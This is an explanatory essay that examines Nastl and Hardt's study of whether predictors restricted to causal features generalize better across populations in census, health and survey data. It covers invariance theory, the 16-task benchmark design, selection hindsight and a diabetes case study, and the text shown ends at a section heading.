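# Do predictors restricted to causal features generalize better? Comparisons on census, health and survey data

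## Causal features, changing populations and the expected advantage

Much applied machine learning works on tables. Each row describes a person, a hospital stay or a school, and each column records one attribute. A model predicts one column, the target, from the others, the features. It learns from rows where the target is known, and its users then apply it to rows where the target is missing.

Those new rows often come from somewhere else. A hospital may buy a model trained on another region's patients, or a state agency may reuse one built for a neighbouring state. A *domain* is a population or setting that supplies data. *In-domain accuracy* is the share of correct predictions on held-out rows from the training domains, and *out-of-domain accuracy* is the share on rows from domains not used in training. The *shift gap* is out-of-domain accuracy minus in-domain accuracy, so a model with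 84% in-domain accuracy and 79% out-of-domain accuracy has a gap of −5 percentage points.

Models typically lose accuracy when they are applied to a new population, and many researchers have looked to causal knowledge for a remedy. They reason that a model should lose less accuracy if it uses only the columns that influence the target. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, ran the largest direct test of this expectation and found that the causal model was not more accurate out of domain in any of 16 prediction tasks. They questioned how often real tables meet the conditions of the mathematical argument behind the expectation, but did not dispute the argument itself.

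### Causes, effects and other correlates

Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, describe an insurer who uses a car's colour and number of safety features to predict whether its driver will file a claim. Both correlate with claims, but only the number of safety features is a cause. Installing more of them changes the real probability of a claim, whereas choosing another colour may change only the prediction. Colour might correlate with claims because younger drivers crash more often and also favour certain colours.

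Suppose the table also records whether the driver lost a no-claims discount that year. Drivers lose the discount because they file a claim, so this column is an effect of the target and would predict claims very well.

If the model is used in another country, where fashions in car colour differ, the link between colour and claims may vanish or reverse. Insurers there may let drivers keep the discount after a first claim, which would make the discount a much weaker predictor. But good brakes presumably prevent collisions in much the same way in both countries.

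*Causal features* are columns that almost certainly influence the target and that the target is unlikely to influence. *Anti-causal features* are columns that the target influences and that are unlikely to influence it. A *causal predictor* is a model trained only on causal features, and an *all-feature predictor* is trained on every available column.

### Why the mechanism might carry over

Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, traces the idea that causes give stable predictions to a 1943 paper by the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) illustrates it with the effect of altitude on temperature. Weather stations in two countries may be at different altitudes, but the distribution of temperatures at a given altitude can remain similar because the same physics produces it.

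Let the target Y be a function f of its direct causes and random noise independent of them. The conditional distribution P(Y | causes) then depends only on f and the distribution of the noise. If both are the same in every domain, so is P(Y | causes), even if the distribution of the causes differs. Bühlmann states this as a proposition and calls the proof trivial.

An effect S of the target lacks this protection. By Bayes' rule, P(Y | S) is proportional to P(S | Y) × P(Y), so it can change because the target becomes more common or because the process that turns Y into S changes. With the no-claims discount, both could happen when the model is used in another country.

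Features that are not causes can also have a stable relationship with the target. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) considers domains that differ only in how common each cause is. If the effects depend on the causes only through Y, then P(Y | causes, effects) is proportional to P(Y | causes) × P(effects | Y). Both factors stay fixed across domains, so the best predictor that uses every column also carries over, and it uses more information. Kühne and colleagues prove a more general result for a set that contains the direct causes, the effects of the target that no shift alters directly or further upstream, and other columns that help to interpret those effects. Under any shift that their model allows, the best predictor from this larger set has an expected error no higher than that of the best predictor from the direct causes. In such a model, dropping an effect can help only if the shift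 changes how that effect arises.

### What the argument assumes

The argument for causal predictors depends on three conditions. The table must record all direct causes of the target. The mechanism that produces the target from those causes must be the same in every domain. Differences between domains must not directly affect the target.

Social data can easily violate the condition on mechanisms, because a feature can be a cause in two places and still have a different effect in each. Nastl and Hardt cite research suggesting that smaller classes may improve results in Tennessee but do much less in California. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Shift Happens* that each American state applies its own eligibility rules for food stamps, so the effect of a household's circumstances on whether it receives them can vary by state.

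Missing causes do damage in a less obvious way. Let U be a *hidden confounder*, an unrecorded variable that influences both a recorded feature X and the target. Then

P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | X, u) × P(u | X), summed over the values u of U.

When the hidden confounder U is distributed differently in a new domain, the weights P(u | X) change, and so does the relation between Y and the recorded cause X, even if the mechanism P(Y | X, u) is stable. Reddy and colleagues simulated a case in which Y rises with X inside every domain, but a regression on the pooled data slopes downwards because the average of U differs between domains. Adding another column that carried information about U improved predictions in new domains. Such a column need not be a cause of Y, so discarding non-causal columns can reduce accuracy when there is hidden confounding.

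In practice, nobody knows for certain which features are direct causes. Nastl and Hardt labeled features as causal conservatively and acknowledged that this might exclude real causes, so they also tested a wider set of *arguably causal features*. This set adds columns whose influence on the target is plausible but uncertain, and columns that both influence the target and are influenced by it.

A modeller also cannot verify in advance that the mechanism will hold in the new place. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, note that training data can be used to test whether P(Y | causes) is the same across the training domains, but not whether it will be the same in an unobserved domain. They regard some assumption of this kind as unavoidable because they believe nothing useful can be inferred about an unseen domain without one.

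Even when all three conditions hold, a stable mechanism does not imply stable accuracy. Suppose a causal predictor is right for 95% of the rows with X = 1 and for 60% of those with X = 0. With equal numbers of each its accuracy is 77.5%. In a domain where only a tenth of the rows have X = 1, it falls to 63.5%, although P(Y | X) has not changed at all. This is a *covariate shift*, a change in the distribution of the features. A change in the distribution of the target is a *label shift*, and a change in the distribution of the target given the features is a *concept shift*. The invariance argument rules out concept shift for the causal predictor and leaves the other two possible. (There is one convenient exception: if the noise simply adds to a function of the causes, and its distribution never changes, the expected squared error of the best causal predictor is the same in every domain.)

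### The worst-case guarantee

From these assumptions theorists derive a guarantee. Write f(X) for a prediction from the features X, ℓ for the loss that measures its error, and 𝒬 for the set of all populations that could result from setting the features to arbitrary values while the mechanism behind Y stays fixed. The predictor f_causal, which uses the direct causes alone, then satisfies

$$f_{\text{causal}} \in \arg\min_{f}\ \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}}\ \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ell(Y, f(X))\big]$$

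If each predictor is judged by its average loss in the population where it performs worst, no predictor does better than the causal one.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which X₁ is a cause of Y and X₂ is an effect of it. The paper deliberately allows a vast set of environments, including one in which somebody switches off the Sun. In another, X₂ is set to a million regardless of Y, and others could set it higher still. If a linear rule gives X₂ any weight, its error therefore has no upper limit across these environments. Only the rule that ignores X₂ and uses the true effect of X₁ on Y has a finite worst-case error.

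A guarantee about the worst shift does not establish how well a predictor will do under a typical one. When the population does not change, the goal is the best predictor for that population, as *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020) observes, and that predictor will generally use effects and correlates of the outcome as well as its causes. In *Anchor regression*, Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018) warn that causal parameters can show "conservative predictive performance", which can limit their usefulness in practice. A causal predictor discards the information in the other features even if no severe shift occurs.

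Results about average shifts need more assumptions. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues analysed a linear model with one effect column, whose dependence on the target varies randomly in strength across domains. If that strength averages zero, the causal predictor has an average error at least as low as that of a regression on all columns. If the average is not zero, they prove this advantage only for domains that differ enough. An average of zero means that the column rises with the target in some domains and falls in others, which is unlikely for a column such as a lost no-claims discount.

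### A worked example with two columns

An example with two binary features, X and S, illustrates the issue. X is a fair coin, and the label Y equals X with probability 0.75. S is an effect of Y and equals Y with probability 0.9 in the training domain.

When X and S agree, the best predictor that uses both columns outputs their shared value. S is right and X wrong with probability 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225, and X is right and S wrong with probability 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075, so when they disagree, S is three times as likely to be right. The best all-feature predictor therefore always outputs S and scores 90%, while the causal predictor outputs X and scores 75%.

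In a new domain, X and Y behave as before, but S equals Y with a different probability q. The all-feature predictor's accuracy is now q, while the causal predictor's is still 75%.

| q in the new domain | All-feature accuracy | All-feature shift gap | Causal accuracy | Causal shift gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 90% | 0 | 75% | 0 |
| 0.80 | 80% | −10 points | 75% | 0 |
| 0.75 | 75% | −15 points | 75% | 0 |
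| 0.60 | 60% | −30 points | 75% | 0 |
| 0.10 | 10% | −80 points | 75% | 0 |

The worst-case guarantee holds in this example. At q = 0 the all-feature predictor is wrong every time. No rule has a worst case better than the 75% accuracy of X, because at q = 0.5 column S is pure noise and nothing beats X. But S is the better choice for anyone who expects q to stay above 0.75. The all-feature predictor would average 50% accuracy if q were equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and 82.5% if that range were 0.7 to 0.95.

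The bottom row has been important in the debate. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) analysed nearly the same pair of columns in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, as an abstract version of an image test by Arjovsky and colleagues, who coloured handwritten digits red or green so that colour usually matched the label in training but not afterwards. Colour matched the label 90% of the time in one training domain and 80% in the other, so the pooled predictor followed colour and was wrong 90% of the time once the correlation flipped. This shows how badly an all-feature predictor can fail, but it is not evidence that columns in census or health data flip in this way between states or hospitals. In their own simulations, Nastl and Hardt found that causal features give the best out-of-domain accuracy only when the shift is strong.

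In the row for q = 0.8, the all-feature predictor loses 10 points in the new domain and the causal predictor loses none, yet the all-feature predictor is still 5 points more accurate there. A smaller drop in accuracy therefore does not guarantee higher accuracy in the new domain. Out-of-domain accuracy is in-domain accuracy plus the shift gap, so the causal predictor is more accurate there only if the all-feature predictor's extra loss exceeds its in-domain lead, which is 15 points here.

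A predictor can also have a small drop in accuracy because its accuracy was low to begin with. The *constant predictor* ignores every column and always outputs the label that is more common in the training domains. In this example the two labels are equally common everywhere, so its accuracy is 50% in both the training domains and every new domain. Its shift gap is zero, the same as the causal predictor's, even though the causal predictor's accuracy is 25 points higher.

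## The sixteen-task comparison: design and overall result

In the worked example, the better predictor depended on how much the relationship between the target and column S changed in the new domain. Nastl and Hardt tested predictors on real data, where nobody sets the size of that change. They used 16 classification tasks, each split into training domains and a test domain. For each task, they trained the same kinds of model separately on all columns, on the arguably causal columns, and on only the causal columns.

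### Where the data come from

Fourteen tasks come from TableShift, a benchmark that Gardner, Popovic and Schmidt published in 2023 to study how models of tabular data perform when the population changes. Nastl and Hardt used its software to prepare the raw files and adopted its choice of domains.

Four of these tasks use the American Community Survey (ACS) of the US Census Bureau. TableShift derived them from Folktables, a collection of prediction tasks that Ding, Hardt and colleagues built from that survey in 2021. Two use the Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System (BRFSS), a health survey, and two use MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients. The other six each have their own source:

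- the American National Election Studies (ANES)
- the US Department of Education's College Scorecard
- logs from the online homework tool ASSISTments
- the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES)
- a 2019 PhysioNet challenge on sepsis
- hospital records of diabetic patients from the UCI repository

Nastl and Hardt added two tasks from earlier work by Hardt and Kim. One uses the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey (MEPS). Its features come from the first interview round of 2019, and its target is whether a person's health care use over the whole year exceeds a threshold. The other uses the 2014 panel of the Survey of Income and Program Participation (SIPP). Its features come from the first wave of interviews, and its target is the ratio of household income to the poverty line in the second wave. Training on citizens and testing on non-citizens imitates a survey that systematically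 misses non-citizens.

| Task and target | Source | Training domains → test domain | All features | Arguably causal | Causal | Rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food stamps: household with a child received them in the past year | ACS | Eight census divisions → East South Central | 28 | 25 | 12 | 840,582 |
| Income: employed adult earns at least $56,000 | ACS | Eight census divisions → New England | 23 | 15 | 4 | 1,664,500 |
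| Public coverage: low-income person has public health insurance | ACS | No disability → disability | 19 | 16 | 8 | 5,916,565 |
| Unemployment | ACS | High-school diploma or more → no diploma | 26 | 21 | 11 | not given |
| Voting in a presidential election | ANES | Northeast, North Central, West → South | 54 | 36 | 8 | 8,280 |
| Diabetes diagnosis | BRFSS | White → other racial groups | 25 | 17 | 4 | 1,444,176 |
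| Hypertension diagnosis, age 50 and over | BRFSS | Underweight or normal weight → overweight or obese | 18 | 14 | 5 | 846,761 |
| College Scorecard: low completion rate | Department of Education | Some types of college → other types | 118 | 34 | 11 | 124,699 |
| ASSISTments: first answer correct | ASSISTments | About 700 schools → 10 schools | 15 | 13 | 9 | 2,667,776 |
| Intensive-care stay longer than 3 days | MIMIC-III | Other insurance or none → Medicare | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | 23,944 |
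| Death in hospital | MIMIC-III | Other insurance or none → Medicare | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | 23,944 |
| Readmission of a diabetic patient | UCI | Other admission sources → emergency room | 46 | 42 | 5 | 99,493 |
| Childhood lead: blood level above the reference value | NHANES | Income above 1.3 times the poverty line → at or below | 7 | 6 | 5 | 27,499 |
| Sepsis within six hours | PhysioNet | Up to 47 hours in intensive care → longer | 40 | 39 | 5 | 1,552,210 |
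| Utilization: health-care use above a threshold | MEPS | Public insurance → private only | 218 | 129 | 20 | 28,512 |
| Poverty: household income at least 3 times the poverty line | SIPP | Citizens → non-citizens | 54 | 43 | 15 | 39,720 |

The two intensive-care tasks have so many columns because each measurement fills 72 of them, three for each of 24 hours. The three columns record whether staff took the measurement, its mean value and the time since the last reading. The 1,445 arguably causal columns therefore cover only 20 kinds of measurement, plus the five causal columns.

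The 16 tasks draw on 11 data sources, so they are not 16 independent tests. The two intensive-care tasks even share the same patients, domains and five causal features.

Some splits also make particular causal features useless in the new domain. State of residence counts as causal in the food-stamp and voting tasks, but their domains are groups of states, so every state in the test domain is absent from the training data. In the public-coverage task, three of the eight causal features record difficulty with hearing, vision or cognition. People without a disability should report none of these difficulties, so a model trained only on such people can learn almost nothing from those features.

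### Rules for sorting the features

Nastl and Hardt sorted the columns by hand, drawing on published research, government sources and, for the intensive-care data, a medical practitioner. They classed columns as causal if they had an almost certain one-way influence on the target. The arguably causal set also includes columns with a plausible or two-way influence. All other columns, such as the survey year, appear only in the all-feature set.

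For example, the voting task has eight causal features under these rules: the election year, state, age, gender, race, occupation, education and whether the person had registered before the election. Another 28 columns are arguably causal, including interest in the campaign, feelings about each party and attendance at political meetings. The remaining 18 mostly record political views, such as opinions on abortion or defence spending, for which Nastl and Hardt saw no obvious causal link with turnout.

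Sorting features by whether they are causal cannot remove confounding, as voter registration illustrates. Almost every state requires registration, so it clearly affects whether a person can vote. But many people presumably register because they already intend to vote, so that intention influences both registration and voting. Nastl and Hardt acknowledge that hidden confounders may affect the relationships between their causal features and the target.

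The strict rules leave half of the tasks with five causal features or fewer. For sepsis, the causal set consists of age, gender, two indicators for the type of intensive-care unit and the time between admission to hospital and admission to intensive care. All 34 vital signs and laboratory values are only arguably causal. For readmission, the causal predictor uses race, gender, age, the payer and the admitting physician's specialty, but not the diagnoses or the number of earlier hospital visits.

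A model restricted to these columns is far from the predictor in the invariance argument, which uses all direct causes. The wider set comes closer, and Nastl and Hardt hoped it would cover every direct cause in the table. But it holds more than three quarters of the columns in nine of the 16 tasks, and all but one for sepsis. In such tasks, comparing arguably causal features with all features may provide little evidence about the value of discarding non-causal columns.

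Only five tasks contain columns that Nastl and Hardt call anti-causal: income, unemployment, diabetes, hypertension and poverty. In the other 11, the all-feature predictor's additional columns have an uncertain or two-way link to the target, or no obvious causal link. Most of the comparison therefore does not test the danger that column S illustrates in the worked example.

The poverty task also uses the term "anti-causal" loosely. Its six anti-causal columns include food assistance and Medicaid in the first wave, but the target comes from the second, so these benefits cannot be effects of the later income. They presumably reflect the household's earlier income, which tends to persist. Household income in the first wave is among the arguably causal features but not the causal ones, so the strict causal predictor has to estimate later income without using earlier income.

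### From a table to a set of results

For each task, Nastl and Hardt followed the same procedure:

1. They divided the rows from the training domains into 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. They set aside 90% of the rows from the test domain for testing. The remaining 10% formed an out-of-domain validation set, which they did not use.
2. For each feature set and each learning method, they tried 50 combinations of settings. A search program called HyperOpt proposed the combinations, and accuracy on the in-domain validation rows guided the search.
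3. From the 50 trained models for each method, they kept the one with the highest in-domain validation accuracy.
4. They added the best pair of in-domain and out-of-domain accuracies that Gardner and colleagues had observed for the task in TableShift.
5. Among these candidates, they kept the *Pareto set* for in-domain and out-of-domain test accuracy. They then discarded any member whose in-domain accuracy was below that of the constant predictor.
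6. They computed the shift gaps of the remaining models and formed another Pareto set, this time for shift gap and out-of-domain accuracy.

One model *Pareto-dominates* another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. The Pareto set contains the models that no other candidate dominates. Suppose model A scores 85% in domain and 78% out of domain, model B scores 83% and 80%, and model C scores 82% and 77%. The Pareto set includes A and B, because each beats the other on one measure, and excludes C, because A beats it on both.

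Twelve learning methods ran on every task, including boosted decision trees and several kinds of neural network. Another 11 need at least two training domains with enough data, and eight tasks met that condition. (ASSISTments has hundreds of training schools but did not qualify, because some of them supply very few rows.) The total for the main results follows from the design:

3 feature sets × 50 trials × (8 tasks × 23 methods + 8 tasks × 12 methods) = 42,000 models.

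Nastl and Hardt trained about 468,000 more models for additional analyses and robustness tests, including tests of single features and random subsets of features.

Each accuracy has a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval, calculated directly from the binomial distribution of the number of correct predictions. With large test sets, this interval is almost the same as the normal approximation, p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed accuracy and n the number of test rows. At 80% accuracy, the interval is about ±2.5 percentage points with 1,000 test rows and ±0.25 points with 100,000.

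The two accuracies behind a shift gap come from separate sets of rows, so its interval combines the uncertainty of both. If Δ̂ is the observed gap and l the lower end of each accuracy interval, the lower end of the interval for the gap is

$$\hat\Delta-\sqrt{(l_{\text{in}}-\hat p_{\text{in}})^2+(l_{\text{out}}-\hat p_{\text{out}})^2}$$

The upper end is calculated in the same way. For example, margins of 0.3 points in domain and 0.4 points out of domain give the gap a margin of 0.5 points.

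These intervals describe the uncertainty from a finite number of test rows, not how much the results would change if the researchers retrained the models or chose a different test domain. The food-stamp task could in principle use millions of survey answers, but it tests only one shift, from eight census divisions to one other.

### The headline counts

| Finding | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| All features had the highest in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy, up to error bars | 16 of 16 |
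| Arguably causal features Pareto-dominated causal features on the two accuracies, up to error bars | 16 of 16 |
| Models on causal features often essentially predicted the majority label | 7 of 16 |
| All features had a significantly smaller loss of accuracy than causal features | 7 of 16 |
| All features and arguably causal features had indistinguishable shift gaps | 15 of 16 |

Contrary to the original expectation, each step from a narrower to a wider set of features kept out-of-domain accuracy the same or raised it, within the error bars. The step from causal to arguably causal features adds no column that Nastl and Hardt considered causally irrelevant. This suggests that the strict causal predictor did badly partly because it lacked useful causes, or at least columns that may be causes.

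The results for the shift gap are less one-sided. Predictors using all features had a significant advantage in seven of the sixteen tasks, and in eight the error bars do not separate the two. Causal features had the advantage only for death in hospital, where the causal predictor essentially output the majority label. The data therefore do not support the idea that causal predictors lose less accuracy, but they do not show that causal predictors usually lose more.

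The shift gaps are also hard to interpret in the seven tasks with near-constant predictions. A causal predictor that almost always outputs the majority label has almost the same shift gap as the constant predictor. That gap depends only on how common the label is in each domain, so it is not evidence about whether causal mechanisms are stable. The constant predictor loses 18.4 points in the College Scorecard task and 2.9 points in the food-stamp task, and it gains 4.0 points in the utilization task.

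The size of the differences varies greatly between tasks. In the plots for income, out-of-domain accuracy ranges from roughly 60% to 80% across the three feature sets and the constant predictor. The range is only about 82.5% to 83.5% for diabetes and about 92.4% to 92.8% for sepsis. In those two tasks, the choice of features could not have made much difference to accuracy, because the constant predictor, which ignores every feature, already does nearly as well as the best model.

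When one label is rare, plain accuracy can fail to show that a predictor is useful. Nastl and Hardt repeated the comparison with *balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracies on the two labels, and report that their findings still hold. The constant predictor always scores 50% on this measure. In the childhood-lead task, the plotted balanced accuracies are within a few percentage points of 50% for every feature set, so even the all-feature models learned little. The task counts towards the 16 out of 16 but is weak evidence for any feature set.

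### "Without exception" and "up to error bars"

Nastl and Hardt posted the first version of the study in February 2024 under the title *Predictors from causal features do not generalize better to new domains*. They reported that all-feature predictors have better accuracy "without exception", and ended the abstract by advising that practitioners might as well train the best possible model on all available features. The version they presented in December 2024 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has a question as its title. Its abstract still includes "without exception", but the advice appears only in the discussion and applies to "these datasets".

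In the results section, Nastl and Hardt qualify the abstract's claim by stating that all features achieve the highest accuracy "up to error bars", so a tie counts as agreement. The count would still be 16 out of 16 if the causal predictor scored slightly higher in a task, but within the margin of error. They do not report in how many tasks the all-feature predictor's lead exceeded the error bars. The counts therefore support the claim that causal predictors were not detectably better in any task, which is close to the original title, but do not by themselves establish that all-feature predictors were better in every task.

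The introduction's summary similarly overstates the results. It describes the drop in accuracy as smaller with all features than with causal features, without qualification, but the body reports a significant difference in only seven of the sixteen tasks. In the abstract, Nastl and Hardt claim only that the drop is "no better" for causal predictors, which fits the counts.

Comparing the predictors row by row could resolve some of the ties. The three predictors for a task are tested on the same rows, but separate intervals for each accuracy ignore this. Suppose two models score 80% and 79% on 10,000 rows. Their intervals are about ±0.8 points, so they overlap. But if the models differ in correctness on only 300 rows, and the better one is right on 200 of those, the difference is far too large to be chance. This comparison could turn some ties into clear leads for the predictors that use all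 features. It could also reveal small leads for those restricted to causal features, if there are any.

### Hindsight in the selection of models

The model selection procedure uses information that a real user would not have. Every choice up to step 3 depends on in-domain data, but the Pareto set in step 5 depends on accuracy in the test domain. The headline figure then shows the best out-of-domain accuracy for each feature set, which is the highest score among a dozen or more candidates on the same rows used to measure success.

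Suppose three methods have similar in-domain accuracy but score 70%, 72% and 75% in the new domain. The figure would show 75%, but a hospital that chose a method before using it in the new domain might get 70%. The plotted values are therefore closer to the best accuracy these methods could reach with each feature set than to the accuracy a user should expect.

All three feature sets benefit from this hindsight, so it does not obviously bias the comparison, but a feature set whose models vary more in the new domain gains more from having its best model selected. The hindsight also strengthens one part of the result, because even with it, the best causal predictor did not detectably beat the best all-feature predictor. To estimate the performance a practitioner would get, one would choose a single model for each feature set by in-domain validation and compare those.

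The rule that discards models below the constant predictor removes models that did poorly in domain but unusually well out of domain, because a model with low in-domain accuracy can belong to the Pareto set only if it does better out of domain than every candidate with higher in-domain accuracy. The rule appears to have mattered for public coverage, the task Nastl and Hardt use to illustrate their procedure. The in-domain scale of that plot shrinks from about 60–80% to about 78–80% once the rule applies. The rule is reasonable, since nobody who sees only in-domain data would choose a model that does worse than a constant guess, but it excludes some models that a study of generalization might want to examine.

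The extra candidate from TableShift may have given one feature set an unfair advantage. Nastl and Hardt added it for compatibility with the benchmark, but they do not specify which feature set received it. TableShift compared learning methods rather than selections of causal features, so its published results presumably come from models with access to all features. If so, only the all-feature set gained a candidate, which could raise its best score but not lower it.

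The extra candidate is unlikely to explain the overall pattern. The utilization and poverty tasks are not part of TableShift, so they had no published result to add, and all features still did at least as well as the restricted sets there. The extra candidate also cannot explain why arguably causal features did as well as or better than causal ones in every task. However, it could make a tie look like a lead in a task where the sets differ by a fraction of a point.

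Other researchers can check this by repeating the selection without the added results. Nastl and Hardt have published their code and summary tables for each task. Eleven of the 16 tasks use openly available data. The data for the other five, including voting and the two intensive-care tasks, have some access restrictions.

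## Diabetes across racial groups: how much depends on the labelling of features

The overall comparison depends on lists of causes that Nastl and Hardt drew up by hand. They use diabetes to illustrate how they sorted the features, so it is a good task for examining where the labels could be wrong and whether that would matter. The data are 1,444,176 BRFSS responses from 2015, 2017, 2019 and 2021. The models are trained only on White respondents to predict a diabetes diagnosis. The test domain pools respondents who gave their race as Black, American Indian or Alaskan Native, Asian, Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander, or another race.

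### How the 25 columns divide

| Group | Columns | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Causal (4) | Education; having smoked at least 100 cigarettes; sex; marital status | Research links each to the risk of diabetes, and a diagnosis is unlikely to change it |
| Arguably causal, in addition to those four (13) | Income; body mass index (BMI), as a number and as a category; days of poor physical health; days of poor mental health; current smoking; daily fruit; daily vegetables; drinks per week; binge drinking; exercise; time since last check-up; being unable to afford a doctor | Each affects the risk, but people with diabetes may also change their habits, gain weight or lose income |
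| Anti-causal (6) | High blood pressure; high cholesterol; stroke; heart disease or heart attack; a recent cholesterol check; health insurance | Diabetes raises the risk of the four conditions, and its costs encourage people to insure themselves |
| Other (2) | State; survey year | No causal link claimed |

The labelling rules treat the two smoking columns differently. Having smoked at least 100 cigarettes is labelled causal because a diabetes diagnosis cannot undo past smoking. Current smoking is labelled only arguably causal because a diagnosis may lead someone to quit. BMI is left off the strict list for a similar reason, since insulin treatment can cause weight gain. The strict causal predictor therefore cannot use obesity, one of the best-known risk factors for diabetes.

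Some of the labels are open to dispute. The case for marital status rests on research into marital stress, but the column records only whether a person is married, divorced and so on, not whether the marriage is stressful. Health insurance is harder to defend as purely anti-causal. The target is a diagnosis, not the disease itself, and people with insurance probably see doctors more often, so they are more likely to find out that they have diabetes. The same applies to a recent cholesterol check, since a doctor who orders one blood test may well order another. Both columns would then belong with the two-way influences.

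Nastl and Hardt write that they "likely made some mistakes" in their classification, and they advise caution in reusing it. They also note a debate about whether sex, which experimenters cannot manipulate, is a cause. They treat it as one, partly because pregnancy can reveal existing metabolic problems.

### The missing age column

The largest problem with the diabetes list is that none of its 25 columns records the respondent's age, even though diabetes becomes much more common with age. The survey does collect this information. Age group is the first causal feature listed for the hypertension task, which uses the same survey.

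Omitting age affects all three feature sets and breaks the condition that the table must record every direct cause. Age also influences several of the remaining columns, which makes it a hidden confounder. For example, older people are more likely to be widowed, and they grew up when smoking was more common and going to university was less common.

Suppose that 8% of people under 60 and 20% of older people have diabetes, regardless of race or marital status. If 90% of widowed White respondents are 60 or over, then 18.8% of them have diabetes. If only 70% of widowed respondents in the test domain are that old, then 16.4% of them have diabetes. The link between being widowed and having diabetes differs between the two groups, although the effect of age is the same.

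Some columns outside the causal set can partly make up for the missing one. High blood pressure, high cholesterol and heart disease all become more common with age, so they give a model some information about a person's age. Reddy and colleagues found the same kind of benefit in their simulation of hidden confounding. The all-feature predictor might therefore do better here even if every label in the table above were correct.

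Age is available in the hypertension task, whose five causal features are age group, race, sex, having smoked 100 cigarettes and a diagnosis of diabetes. Another nine columns are arguably causal, including poverty, employment, diet and alcohol. Two kinds of cancer diagnosis count as anti-causal, although Nastl and Hardt call the link between hypertension and cancer a prime example of major uncertainty.

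The causal predictor for hypertension had no detectable advantage even though its features included age, so the missing age column cannot fully explain the pattern across tasks. But the hypertension features omit another important cause, BMI, which is used to define the task's domains.

Race has the same role in the diabetes task. Nastl and Hardt count race as a cause of hypertension, but note that there is no evidence that genes explain the differences in risk. If race affects diabetes similarly, for instance through unequal living conditions or medical care, then moving from White respondents to other groups changes a cause that is missing from the features. The difference between domains therefore probably affects the target directly in both tasks, so neither is a clean test of the invariance argument. They are still fair tests of the practical advice to use only causal features, since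 a hospital or health agency would face the same kinds of shift.

### What a four-column predictor can show

Nastl and Hardt's published plots for diabetes show accuracies of roughly 87.2% to 87.8% in domain and 82.5% to 83.5% out of domain. These ranges include all three feature sets and the constant predictor, which here always predicts "no diabetes". The best feature set gives the correct prediction for about one more person in a hundred than the worst. With so many respondents, the error bars could still be narrow enough not to overlap.

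Accuracy varies so little because diabetes is fairly uncommon. A model maximises accuracy by outputting "diabetes" only for people whose probability of having it exceeds 50%. Education, smoking history, sex and marital status are unlikely to identify any sizeable group in which more than half have a diagnosis. The best causal predictor would then output "no diabetes" for almost everyone, like the constant predictor.

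Nastl and Hardt do not name the seven tasks in which causal models often essentially predicted the majority label, but diabetes is probably one of them. Even models using only the six anti-causal columns, which include high blood pressure and heart disease, were not significantly more accurate in-domain than the constant predictor. Balanced accuracy, which is a little more informative, has a plotted range of about 50% to 56%, so even the best models found few of the people with diabetes.

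A four-column predictor of this kind can show that a strict causal selection is of little use for classifying people, but it can hardly show whether the causal relationship is stable. Suppose that the rate of diabetes among unmarried men who smoked and left school early is 20% in one group and 35% in another. The relationship differs greatly between the groups, but a model that maximises accuracy predicts "no diabetes" for these men in both, because both rates are below 50%.

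A direct test would compare diabetes rates between White respondents and others who gave the same answers to the four survey questions. With a handful of answers each, the questions allow at most a few hundred combinations, and there are more than a million respondents, so the comparison could be made for most combinations. If the rates differ, the condition that P(Y | causes) is constant across domains fails for these four columns, whatever the accuracies are.

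### How prevalence distorts the shift gap

In the diabetes task, the constant predictor's accuracy drops by 4.70 percentage points between the two domains. The whole drop comes from *prevalence*, the share of people who have the condition, which is 4.70 points higher in the test domain.

The same effect influences the shift gap of every other predictor. Let π be the prevalence. The *sensitivity* of a predictor is the share of people with diabetes whom it identifies, and its *specificity* is the share of people without diabetes whom it correctly clears. Then

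accuracy = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × specificity.

If sensitivity and specificity are the same in both domains, the shift gap is

$$-(\pi_{\text{new}}-\pi_{\text{train}})\times(\text{specificity}-\text{sensitivity}).$$

A predictor can therefore lose accuracy even if its sensitivity (accuracy among people with diabetes) and specificity (accuracy among people without it) are the same in both places. The loss is largest for the constant predictor, which always predicts no diabetes and so has a sensitivity of zero and a specificity of 100%.

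Diabetes prevalences of 12.7% among White respondents and 17.4% among the others would fit both the plotted accuracies and the reported gap. The table applies these prevalences to the constant predictor and to a hypothetical model with 12% sensitivity and 98.5% specificity.

| | In-domain accuracy | Out-of-domain accuracy | Shift gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant predictor | 87.3% | 82.6% | −4.7 points |
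| Invented model | 87.5% | 83.4% | −4.1 points |

The invented model loses less accuracy because it identifies more people with diabetes, which matters more where diabetes is more common, and not because its features have a more stable link to the condition. Its lead over the constant predictor grows from 0.2 to 0.8 points even as its accuracy falls. The plotted gaps for the real models range from about −5.0 to −4.2 points, so differences in how many cases they identify could account for much of the variation between feature sets.

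If the models were trained on the other racial groups and tested on White respondents, the ranking would reverse. The constant predictor would gain 4.7 points and the invented model only 4.1, so the constant predictor would be the more robust of the two by the shift gap, even though it uses no features. A better comparison would report sensitivity and specificity separately in each domain, or at least report each gap alongside the constant predictor's.

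Nastl and Hardt also list a measure of label shift for every task, but the values for diabetes and hypertension may have been swapped. In several tasks, including hospital readmission and college completion, the listed value is the square of the constant predictor's gap. For diabetes that square is 0.0022, but the list gives 0.0332 for diabetes and 0.0022 for hypertension.

### Checks for a wrong label

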